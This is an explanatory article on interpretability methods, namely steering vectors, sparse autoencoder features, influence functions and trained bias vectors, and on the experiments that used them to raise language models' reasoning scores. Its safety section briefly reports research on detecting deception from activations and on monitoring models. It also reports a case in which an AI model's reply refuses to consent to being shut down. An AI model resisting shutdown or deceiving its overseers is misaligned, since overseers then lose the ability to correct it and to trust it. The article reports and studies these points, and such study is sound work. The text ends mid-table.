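# Interpretability findings that improve AI reasoning, and what they mean for safety research

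## How looking inside a model can lead to a better model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Most current work in the field concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers design the training process, but training produces the model's computations, which nobody wrote down and few people understand. Researchers often justify interpretability as safety work, arguing that people who know how a model arrives at its answers are more likely to notice when something is wrong with it. Some of the same methods have also raised models' scores on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks.

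### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. After the last layer, a step called the unembedding converts the last token's list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher score makes a token more likely to come next. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers the model computes for a token at a given layer are called activations.

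Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a head can carry information about "Dallas" to the last position, where the model uses it to predict the next word. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Each of its neurons activates when a certain pattern appears in its input, then adds its own fixed vector to the output.

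Neither part overwrites what came before. Both add their results to a running vector, the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer changes the residual stream x like this:

x_new = x + attention(x) + MLP(x + attention(x))

The residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Much of interpretability depends on this fact. Researchers can break the sum into its terms to see what each component contributed, and they can add a term of their own, which stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

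### Steering vectors, with a worked example

A steering vector is a fixed direction that someone adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes how to make one from two prompts with opposite meanings, such as one about love and one about hate. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, records the residual stream activations at some layer, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Later versions use many examples and subtract the mean activation without the behaviour from the mean activation with it. These methods assume that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, which seems to hold approximately and not everywhere.

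Suppose a toy model's residual stream has only three numbers and goes straight to the scoring step. The model is halfway through a maths problem, and two tokens could come next: "So", which continues the solution, and "Wait", which begins a second look at the previous line. The activation is h = (1, 1, 0), and the unembedding holds three weights for each token, (2, 0, 1) for "So" and (0, 1, 2) for "Wait". Multiplying the activation by each token's weights number by number and adding the results gives "So" a score of 2 and "Wait" a score of 1. The softmax function, the usual way to convert scores to probabilities, then gives "So" 73% and "Wait" 27%.

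Now add the direction v = (0, 1, 1) with strength a = 1. The activation becomes h + a·v = (1, 2, 1), and the scores become 3 and 4. Both tokens gained, but "Wait" gained more, and it now has the 73%. Other strengths give other results:

| Strength a | h + a·v | Score of "So" | Score of "Wait" | Probability of "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1, 0, −1) | 1 | −2 | 5% |
| 0 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 27% |
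| 0.5 | (1, 1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 1 | (1, 2, 1) | 3 | 4 | 73% |
| 5 | (1, 6, 5) | 7 | 16 | 99.99% |

If second looks tend to catch mistakes, a moderate push could raise the model's score on maths problems without changing its weights. At a strength of 5, the model would write "Wait" almost regardless of the problem, so experimenters have to tune the strength *a*. Steering is also less predictable in real models than in the toy example. Experimenters usually add the vector at a middle layer, and all the later layers then transform the shifted stream in ways that nobody can work out by hand. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which the effect varied a good deal between behaviours and was sometimes the opposite of the intended one.

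### Circuits, features and influence functions

A circuit is a small set of components that together carry out a particular task inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, using the sentence about Dallas. Components that respond to "Dallas" activated components that stand for Texas, and these, together with others that stand for "capital", pushed the model towards "Austin". The tracing method uses a simplified stand-in for the model, so the circuit it finds is only a hypothesis about the real model. The researchers tested the hypothesis by suppressing the real model's Texas components and switching on the California ones, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step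 exists, but the example is a selected success, since the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

Single neurons make poor building blocks for such diagrams, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, by using directions that overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a second network whose task is to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few active "features" from a very large pool, each with its own direction. Training minimises

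‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the feature activations)

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises a bad copy, the second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in text and in pictures. Others responded to deception, power-seeking or flattery, and turning them up or down changed what the model wrote, so a feature's direction can itself serve as a steering vector. The team warned against reading too much into the mere existence of a deception feature, since a model has to represent lying in order to discuss it.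 The dictionary was also far from tidy: roughly 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

An influence function begins at the other end, with the training data. It estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had more or less weight. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, give the estimated change from leaving out one of N training sentences as

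(1/N) · qᵀ H⁻¹ g

Here g is the gradient of the model's error on that sentence, which describes how training on the sentence would change the model's parameters. The vector q is the gradient of the behaviour of interest, and H describes the curvature of the training error around the trained model's parameters. The estimate is large when training on the sentence would change the parameters in directions that strongly affect the behaviour. H is too big to invert for a large model, so *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses an approximation, which it applies to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

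In neural networks, the formula describes a more local response around the trained parameters, which is not a reliable prediction of what retraining would do, so the convincing check is to retrain. Dai and colleagues did this with five small models of about 67 million parameters, testing 15 points of English grammar. For each point, they set aside sentences that illustrated it directly, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, and trained again from scratch. For all 15 points in all five models, accuracy fell further than after removing 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency, with a median extra drop of about 12 percentage points. The result shows that influence scores can find training data that affect a model's performance, although grammar in a tiny model is very different from mathematics in a large one.

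### Three routes from a finding to a higher score

Researchers can use what they find inside a model in three places, and the most direct is the running computation. They can change it by adding a steering vector, or by turning a feature or an attention head up or down. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes work by Galichin and colleagues, who looked for sparse autoencoder features that are active when a model expresses uncertainty or reconsiders. Amplifying these features made the answers longer and the reasoning better. Such changes take little compute, and the user can switch them off.

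The second route changes the model itself. A researcher who has located the components that matter for a task can train only those and freeze the rest. In another case from the survey, Tan and colleagues found that a model's early layers keep more possibilities open than the later ones, and designed a training method that concentrates on the early layers. These changes are permanent and require full access to the weights. A finding about a circuit can also suggest a new architecture with a built-in mechanism that existing models had to learn or could not learn well.

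The third route is to change the model's training data rather than its design. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that knowing how a model uses specific examples could help developers choose better training data. A developer could, for instance, score each candidate example for its influence on correct solutions to maths problems, keep the highest-scoring ones, and train as usual. This is the reverse of Dai and colleagues' removal experiment.

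Each route needs a different comparison. Researchers can test a steering vector by running the same model with and without it, but comparing it with a random vector of the same size is a better test. When the method involves more training, the training alone may explain the gain, so the fair comparison is an equal amount of training on randomly chosen components or data.

### What counts as an interpretability-derived intervention

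An interpretability-derived intervention is a change to a model, its computation or its training data that someone chose by examining the model's internals or by tracing its behaviour to training examples. A better prompt does not count, and neither does ordinary fine-tuning, where a developer trains all the weights on more data without investigating what they do. The vector in the toy example would count if someone found it by comparing activations.

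Vectors produced by training are harder to classify. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, distinguish steering vectors computed from contrasting examples, optimised vectors, and vectors built from sparse autoencoder features. An optimised vector can come from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and an algorithm adjusts the vector to make rewarded answers more likely. According to Zhang and colleagues, Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector this way and matched the reasoning performance of models that had gone through full reinforcement learning. The idea of adding one direction to the residual stream owes a lot to interpretability, and researchers can study the finished vector to learn what training changed. But a reward signal determined the direction, and nobody had to understand the model's workings first. Such a vector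 is closely related but strictly falls outside the definition, so its results should be counted separately from those of vectors that researchers found by studying a model's internals.

Influence functions are another borderline case. They count as interpretability because they trace behaviour to training examples, but they need not involve any mechanism inside the model. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) explains that dropping the Hessian term, H, to save computation reduces the score to a measure of how well two gradients match. Calculating that score doesn't require identifying any head, neuron or feature. Sharkey and colleagues place influence functions in an older strand of interpretability than the mechanistic kind, which reverse-engineers a network's computations. If a model improves after influence-based data selection, that is evidence that tracing behaviour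 to data is useful, but very little evidence that anyone understands the model's circuits.

### Why a better score raises a question for safety researchers

Safety researchers study models' internals because behaviour alone has too many possible explanations. Grosse and colleagues observe that an output could come from memorised text, from real problem-solving, or from a system that tells people what they want to hear but doesn't share their values. They considered the last case extreme and very unlikely in the models of 2023. A method that detects deception from activations could tell such cases apart. Sharkey and colleagues also hope to use internals to audit models before release, monitor them in use and search more efficiently for prompts that make them misbehave.

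Interpretability can also help find the causes of bad behaviour. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". In a model with 52 billion parameters, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. However, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) concludes that interpretability cannot yet replace thorough tests of behaviour.

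Knowledge of a mechanism can be used to make a model more capable as well as safer. Somebody who finds the components a model uses to recheck its work can use them to check whether its reasoning is sound, or to make it solve harder problems. Sharkey and colleagues list both safety monitoring and better training among the field's goals. A technique that improves lie detection and also raises maths scores has a capabilities externality, which is an increase in AI capability that safety research causes as a side effect. It counts as differential progress only if it advances safety relative to capabilities, a stricter standard than advancing safety in absolute terms. Researchers disagree about how often techniques meet this standard and whether to publish those that don't.

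## Experiments that add a direction computed from examples

The simplest intervention derived from interpretability is to add a steering vector computed from examples, which requires no training. Because the model's weights stay the same, it is easy to attribute a change in the score to the vector.

### From two sets of runs to a vector

For reasoning, the two sets of runs to contrast, D₊ and D₋, might be correct and incorrect solutions. With h for the activation after some layer, at one token or averaged over several, the steering vector is

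v = (mean of h over D₊) − (mean of h over D₋)

The experimenter then tries several layers and strengths on a separate set of problems, keeps the best combination, and adds the vector at each token while the model answers the test problems.

Subtraction removes only what the two sets have in common. If the correct solutions come mostly from easy problems, v will point partly towards "easy problem", and if they are shorter, partly towards "short answer". Comparing runs on the same problem helps with this. Averaging activations over a whole solution also picks up its vocabulary, while the activation at the last token is more informative about what the model will write next. Activations in early layers still depend heavily on the current word, so a vector computed from them may do little more than promote certain words.

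Choosing the layer and strength that score best on the test itself, rather than on separate problems, can inflate the result. Suppose a model solves 60% of a 500-problem test. That score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the best of 20 independent tries would be about 4 points too high on average, even if none of the vectors had any effect. The real inflation is usually smaller because neighbouring strengths give similar answers, but many of the gains below are only a few points.

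### Solved problems against random characters

*Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* (Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich, 2025) tested the method on three tasks. The easiest was to complete a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave the groceries to" with the right name. The second, from the bAbI collection, required short deductions (mice are afraid of wolves, Gertrude is a mouse, so what is Gertrude afraid of?). The third was GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The models were Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, which were built for interpretability research, and the more capable Mistral-7B-Instruct. The numbers are their sizes in billions of parameters.

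For D₊ they recorded the activation at the last token of solved examples. For the opposite, asking the model for a wrong answer worked poorly, and they suggest that producing one on request might itself count as good reasoning. They instead used either the model's real mistakes or strings of 75 random characters. For the main results they replaced the plain average with the direction along which the differences vary most (the first principal component). They added this direction only at the middle layer, at strengths from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and from −3 to 3 for Mistral.

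The two Pythia models improved slightly at choosing the right name but couldn't do the other tasks well enough to test. Mistral improved on both bAbI and GSM8K. Højer and colleagues plot accuracy against steering strength but don't state the scores before and after steering, so the size of the gains is hard to judge. In one of their examples, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. Without steering, Mistral answered 2.5 bolts. At a strength of −2.6, it worked out that the white fibre came to 1 bolt and correctly answered 3. In another example, at a strength of 3, Mistral made an arithmetic mistake on a problem it had solved without steering.

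They didn't compare these "control vectors" with a baseline, such as a random vector of the same length. They also split the data into only training and test sets, with no validation set for choosing the strength. The best strength on GSM8K was negative, but this doesn't necessarily mean that pushing away from good reasoning helped, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. The method therefore didn't predict which way to push, and trying both ways gave two chances to find an improvement by luck.

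The bAbI vector raised Mistral's GSM8K score by almost as much as the GSM8K vector did, and the GSM8K vector also helped on bAbI. This is a small out-of-distribution test, meaning that the problems differ in kind from those used to build the intervention. Højer and colleagues take the result as a sign that the vector captures something about how the model handles reasoning tasks in general. Where the contrast was with random characters, there may be a simpler explanation, since any two vectors built that way share the direction from gibberish to ordinary text. Højer's summary, *Improving reasoning in language models via representation engineering*, modestly presents the finding as evidence that models don't handle reasoning very differently from things like the mood of a text.

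### More backtracking is not the same as more correct answers

Other researchers start from a specific behaviour. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, studied the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1. These models write a long chain of thought before they answer. On 100 tasks, their responses averaged 27.6 sentences, while those of comparable ordinary models averaged 14.4. A larger share of their sentences also expressed uncertainty or showed backtracking, in which the model drops one approach and tries another.

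To find the directions behind these habits, the team generated 500 chains of thought on tasks from ten categories, including logic, spatial puzzles and probability, and GPT-4o labelled the passages by behaviour. For each behaviour, D₊ held the activations in the labelled passages and at the token just before each one, where the model presumably selects the behaviour, while D₋ held those from the whole dataset. The team chose the layer using attribution patching, which estimates with little compute how much adding a vector would change the prediction of the next token. It multiplies the vector by the gradient, which describes how sensitive the prediction is to each number in the activation. The team skipped early layers whose vectors resembled word embeddings, and selected layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama version and layers 17 and 18 for backtracking and uncertainty in the smallest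 Qwen version.

On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector increased backtracking and subtracting it reduced it. The uncertainty vector worked the same way in all three models tested. This is good evidence of control over a reasoning behaviour, but Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the text showed the behaviour, not how many answers were right. A model that backtracks more will sometimes catch a mistake and sometimes abandon a correct solution, so its score may rise or fall.

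In the next experiment, less reflection gave the higher score. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen version of the same DeepSeek family and built on an earlier method called SEAL. SEAL searches chains of thought for paragraphs with words like "wait" or "alternatively", which it treats as moments of reflection or a change of strategy. It then subtracts the average activation of the other paragraphs from the average for these. The resulting vector points towards reflection, so adding it with a negative strength suppresses reflection.

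Zhuang and colleagues doubted that the keywords reliably identified the behaviour. In solutions to 100 training problems from MATH, a set of competition maths problems, they found 541 paragraphs containing the keywords. They cut the text just before each one and had the model continue it ten times. The behaviour returned in 16.7% of continuations on average, and in 292 cases it never returned. They kept the 36 places where it returned at least eight times out of ten, and removed four directions that mostly reflected the question's subject. They applied the resulting vector at layer 20 of 28, with a strength of −100, at the start of paragraphs. On MATH-500, a separate test of 500 problems, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 78.4%, compared with 73.4% for SEAL.

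A simple mathematical model explains why the selection might help. If the language model is committed to reflecting at only a fraction p of the chosen places, the average activation contains p times the reflection direction, plus noise. Selection raised p from 0.167 to about 0.9, a factor of 5.4. But averaging over 36 places instead of 541 increases the noise by a factor of about 3.9 if the noise is independent, so the net advantage should be closer to 1.4. The team also built five vectors from randomly chosen sets of 36 places. With answers limited to 1,024 tokens, these averaged 42.5%, SEAL scored 42.6% and the selected places gave 49.6%. Selection therefore helped, but SEAL and the random sets already gave most of the improvement over the unsteered model, which scored 18.2% under the same limit.

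Much of the benefit may come from finishing within the token limit. Steering cut the average response from 1,547 words to 1,008, and a model that runs out of tokens before giving an answer gets no credit. The full method gained 32 points with a limit of 1,024 tokens but only 18 with a limit of 4,096. The team also picked the eight-out-of-ten threshold using MATH-500 scores, although they chose the steering strength on separate problems.

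The same vector, without being recomputed, also improved two other models of the same size and architecture. Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B went from 66.2% to 81.6%, and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview from 72.6% to 81.2%. The vector's effect is therefore unlikely to depend on a quirk of one model's weights. But the models had similar training, so these results are weak evidence about whether it would work in less similar models.

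In the experiment by Galichin and colleagues described in the previous section, *amplifying* features linked to uncertainty and reconsidering improved a model's reasoning. Here, suppressing reflection improved it. These results can both be true because the best amount of reflection depends on the model, the problems and how much the model can write, so neither vector should be treated as a general control for reasoning ability.

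### Steering towards steps that make progress

One response is to label examples by whether a step was useful, whatever behaviour it showed. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, did this with Qwen3 models of four sizes, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Using 200 maths prompts, they selected the fifth of places between reasoning steps where the model was least sure of its next token. At each place the model wrote 32 possible next steps, and GPT-5.6 judged whether each one made real progress. Two PhD students checked 200 of these labels, and both accepted 86.5% of them.

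The team took the activation of each useful step and subtracted the average activation of the useless steps written at the same place. Because the problem and the preceding text are the same for both, this avoids much of the bias from easy problems and different topics. They then grouped similar places into 8 to 10 regions and kept 4 to 8 vectors for each. When a steered model reaches an uncertain point in a new problem, the method finds the closest region, picks one of its vectors at random, and adds it until the end of the step, more strongly when the model is less certain. They used the layer where a linear classifier best separated useful from useless steps, which was 60% to 80% of the way through the network.

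The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six maths tests. With four attempts, a problem counts as solved if any of the four is correct.

| Model | One attempt, unsteered | One attempt, steered | Four attempts, unsteered | Four attempts, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.1 | 53.1 | 61.1 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9 | 69.7 | 72.4 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.6 | 71.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 |
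| Qwen3-14B | 70.6 | 74.6 | 78.6 | 84.4 |

The averages make the method look somewhat better than it is. Three of the six tests are contests with only 30 problems each, and the smallest model's jump from 63.3% to 76.7% on one of them, with four attempts, is a difference of four problems. On the three larger tests, the same model's single-attempt gains were between 0.8 and 1.9 points. But steering beat the unsteered model on all six tests at all four sizes, which would be unlikely if steering had no effect. The token limit was 32,768, and responses got only slightly shorter on the contest where the team measured length, so the gains are much less likely than those of Zhuang and colleagues to come from responses finishing within the limit.

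All the vectors came from maths, but they also improved results in science and programming. With one attempt per question, the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 61.2% to 64.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 62.3% to 64.9% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. This is stronger evidence that the vectors generalise than a gain on another set of maths problems would be.

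It is less clear that the gain comes entirely from the *progress* part of the direction. Four attempts help more when they differ from one another, and adding a randomly chosen vector at uncertain moments makes them differ. Zhang and colleagues did compare their method with one that simply adds more randomness to the choice of uncertain tokens. That raised the largest model's score with four attempts from 78.6% to 80.8%, well short of the 84.4% reached with their method. They also shuffled the regions, so that the model got vectors meant for a different situation. The smallest model's average over all nine tests fell by about 5%, which still left about half of its gain over the unsteered model. Perhaps some of the direction is common to all regions, or perhaps any push helps at these points. Testing random directions of the same length would have helped distinguish these explanations, but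 the study's ablations don't include them.

### Features for words and features for symbols

In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) split the activation into features with a sparse autoencoder, whereas the methods so far treat it as a whole. GPT-4.1 wrote two solutions to each of 100 maths problems, one explaining the steps in words and one using only symbols. The team ran both through the model being studied, averaged each feature's activation over each text, and took the absolute difference between the averages. Features for commas and sentence breaks are about equally active in both versions, so they mostly cancel. The remaining features include one for numerical expressions and another for statements about how variables are related. The team then picked one of the features with the largest differences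 and added its direction to the residual stream.

A large difference in this contrast means a feature is typical of words or of symbols. Because the contrast doesn't involve right and wrong answers, only a trial can show whether amplifying the feature helps.

Many models have no published sparse autoencoder, so the team also derived a version of the method that doesn't need one. For each of 100 problems, they subtracted the average activation on the symbolic solution from the average on the verbal one, and made the differences the columns of a matrix A. They then looked for the unit vector z that maximizes ‖Aᵀz‖², which is the direction along which the verbal and symbolic versions differ most. The solutions are the leading eigenvectors of AAᵀ, and the team tried the first ten. This approach is close to Højer and colleagues' use of a principal component. The argument that it imitates a sparse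 autoencoder depends on the assumptions that a few features account for most of each difference and that their directions are nearly at right angles to each other.

| Model | Steering | GSM8K | MATH, levels 3–4 | High-school maths | MathOAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 60.3 | 21.5 | 24.8 | 30.2 |
| | Autoencoder feature | 62.7 | 21.5 | 27.0 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 88.0 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 60.2 |
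| | Autoencoder feature | 90.7 | 50.6 | 52.2 | 62.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | None | 82.7 | 78.1 | 73.0 | 78.6 |
| | Autoencoder feature | 85.7 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 83.4 |
| | No autoencoder | 85.7 | 82.8 | 78.2 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 1.5B | None | 70.0 | 65.2 | 65.6 | 74.2 |
| | No autoencoder | 74.0 | 69.1 | 66.7 | 77.0 |

The gains are mostly between 1 and 5 points, and they are probably somewhat inflated. Li and colleagues used 300 GSM8K problems to look for good features and strengths, and the GSM8K scores in the table also come from 300 problems. A 3-point gain on GSM8K is nine problems, and the standard error is about 2 points. The 100 problems used to identify the features came from MathOAI, which is also one of the tests. The method involved some discretion too. With one of the autoencoders, the original formula selected too many noisy features, so the team averaged the differences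 before taking the absolute value.

On the one model where the researchers tried both versions, the version without an autoencoder did at least as well on three of four tests. So the readable features may have helped the researchers decide what to look for, but the higher score didn't depend on those features.

### Whether the direction deserves its name

Comparing the same model with and without a vector shows only that adding the vector changed the score. Zhuang and colleagues provide the best evidence that the particular direction matters, because they reported SEAL's scores over a wide range of strengths. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, accuracy was 18.2% without steering. It rose to 25.8%, 34.8% and 42.6% at strengths of −20, −50 and −100, and fell to 12.6%, 7.0% and 3.8% at 20, 50 and 70. An arbitrary vector would be unlikely to help that much at negative strengths and hurt that much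 at positive ones.

None of this establishes that the direction represents what researchers say it does. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such labels were accurate. They took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and reworded real reasoning so that they stayed inactive, and no feature passed every test.

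They suggest that this result comes from how sparse autoencoders work. A word like "wait" produces much the same pattern each time, so one feature can represent it with little sparsity penalty. Reasoning varies from problem to problem and is spread thinly over many directions, each of which the penalty pushes towards zero. The result covers only single features under a strict definition, so some larger pattern of activity might still track reasoning. In a small steering study, the features Ma and colleagues tried barely changed benchmark scores. But even a feature that only detects "wait" could raise a score, for the same reason as in the earlier toy example.

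The same doubt applies to vectors computed without an autoencoder. The vector that Zhuang and colleagues identify with reflection might equally represent a tendency to keep writing, and in either case subtracting it should help under a token limit. An experimenter could distinguish the two by building a second vector from long and short solutions that contain no reflection, then checking whether subtracting it has the same effect.

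## Experiments that train the added vector, and whether the ability was already there

Researchers can train the added vector instead of computing it from examples. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to turn an ordinary "base" model into a reasoning or "thinking" model, and it normally adjusts billions of weights. If adding a few trained vectors works nearly as well while the weights stay frozen, reinforcement learning may be mostly elicitation, meaning it gets the model to show an ability it already has. Trained vectors fall just outside the definition of an interpretability-derived intervention and are useful mainly as evidence about what reasoning training changes.

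### One vector per layer

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all of a model's weights and added one trainable vector to the residual stream after each layer. Each layer's vector is the same for every token and every problem. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so the vectors contain 131,072 trainable numbers in total, about 0.0016% of the model's size.

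During training, the model writes several solutions to each maths problem. A solution earns a reward r of 1 if it puts the correct answer in a required box, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then compares each solution with the average for that problem:

a = r − (mean reward of all solutions to the problem)

Training adjusts the vectors to make solutions with a positive *a* more likely and those with a negative *a* less likely. If one solution in four is right, its *a* is 0.75 and the other three have −0.25. If all four are wrong, *a* is 0 for each of them and the problem doesn't change the vectors. Training therefore has to start from solutions that the model sometimes finds by itself.

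Sinii and colleagues compared the trained vectors with full fine-tuning on the same rewards. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six maths tests. The last column is the gain from the vectors as a share of the gain from full fine-tuning.

| Model | Untrained | Vectors only | All weights | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 95% |
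| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 | 107% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 68% |

The vectors match full fine-tuning everywhere except on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, possibly because a fixed vector can't adapt to the current token. In a smaller experiment, the team replaced the vectors with low-rank adapters, which are small trained matrices whose output does depend on the token. Adapting to the token recovered only part of the difference. After training on the school math problems of GSM8K, base Llama scored 70.4% on that test with vectors, 74.2% with adapters and 76.5% with full fine-tuning. When trained and tested on the harder MATH problems, it scored 22.1%, 24.3% and 27.4%, respectively.

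Some of the untrained scores are suspiciously low. On MATH-500, Sinii and colleagues report 0.9% for untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B and 57.5% with the vectors. But Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, got 39.1% with the same untrained model and test, using their own prompt and a language model as the grader. They got 32.3% from base Llama, more than Sinii and colleagues got after training either the vectors (25.7%) or all the weights (29.8%). So for these two models, a good part of the measured gain probably comes from learning to present an answer in the expected form. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model is a better test because its untrained scores in the two studies nearly agree, at 61.7% and 63.4%. The vectors raised its score to 80.0%.

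### What the trained vectors do

In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best single vectors brought the average score on the six tests to about 40%, compared with 42.9% for vectors at every layer and 43.8% for full fine-tuning.

The last layer's vector is the easiest to understand because only the scoring step comes after it, so it can only raise or lower each token's score by a fixed amount. The vector pointed most strongly towards the word "To", and nearly all of its effect was on the first token of the answer, as in "To solve this problem, we…". When the team added "To" to the end of the untrained model's prompt, with no vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured word was "Step",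 and the effect was similar but weaker.

The size of this improvement depends on whether the untrained model's baseline comes from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, or from sampling, which picks tokens according to their probabilities. Untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B averages 24.8% with greedy decoding but only 14.3% with sampling, and the follow-up tested the trained models with sampling. The last-layer vector reached 29.4%, which closes half of the gap to full fine-tuning from the sampled baseline but only a quarter from the greedy one. Some of the gain from training comes from making the model's output less random. The word "To" also added 10 to 11 points under greedy decoding, so a one-word change to the prompt took the untrained model to roughly 35%, more than halfway from its greedy score to the fully trained model's score.

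*Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning* is consistent with these findings. It attributes the poor maths results of one method that trains changes to activations mainly to models struggling to write good opening steps.

Vectors in earlier layers affect more than the opening of the response. The one before the last layer in Qwen raised the score to 36.9%. The team added it at different points inside the last layer and found that most of its effect doesn't depend on changing which tokens the attention heads attend to. The MLP uses the vector to make words about the process more likely, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", along with the symbols that begin a comment in Python code. This may make the model less likely to finish too early. The middle layers' vectors help most, but nobody has yet explained how they work in similar detail.

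The vectors also work in some closely related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the improvement it got from its own vectors. But vectors trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

### A base model with borrowed timing

Reasoning training might teach a model how to do things such as check a result or set a subgoal, and when to do them. To separate the two, Venhoff and colleagues built a hybrid in which a base model writes the text and a thinking model trained from that base model determines when to apply steering.

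They began by averaging the thinking model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning and training very small sparse autoencoders, with 5 to 15 features, on the averages. Each feature served as a category of reasoning step. Next they fed the thinking model's text to the base model and found the places where the two models would have chosen different next tokens. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the thinking model's choice at those places. A small network, trained at the same time, sets the vector's strength.

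On a new problem, both models predict the next token from the text so far. If their predictions match, the hybrid outputs that token. If they differ, the autoencoder selects a category from the thinking model's activations, and the base model generates the token with that category's vector added. The hybrid steers only about 5% to 12% of tokens when the thinking model was trained with reinforcement learning alone.

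The measure of success is the share of the gap between the base model and the thinking model that the hybrid closes:

share recovered = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH-500. The Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models were trained only with reinforcement learning. The R1-Distill models were trained by imitation, and QwQ was trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning.

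| Base model | Thinking model | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% |
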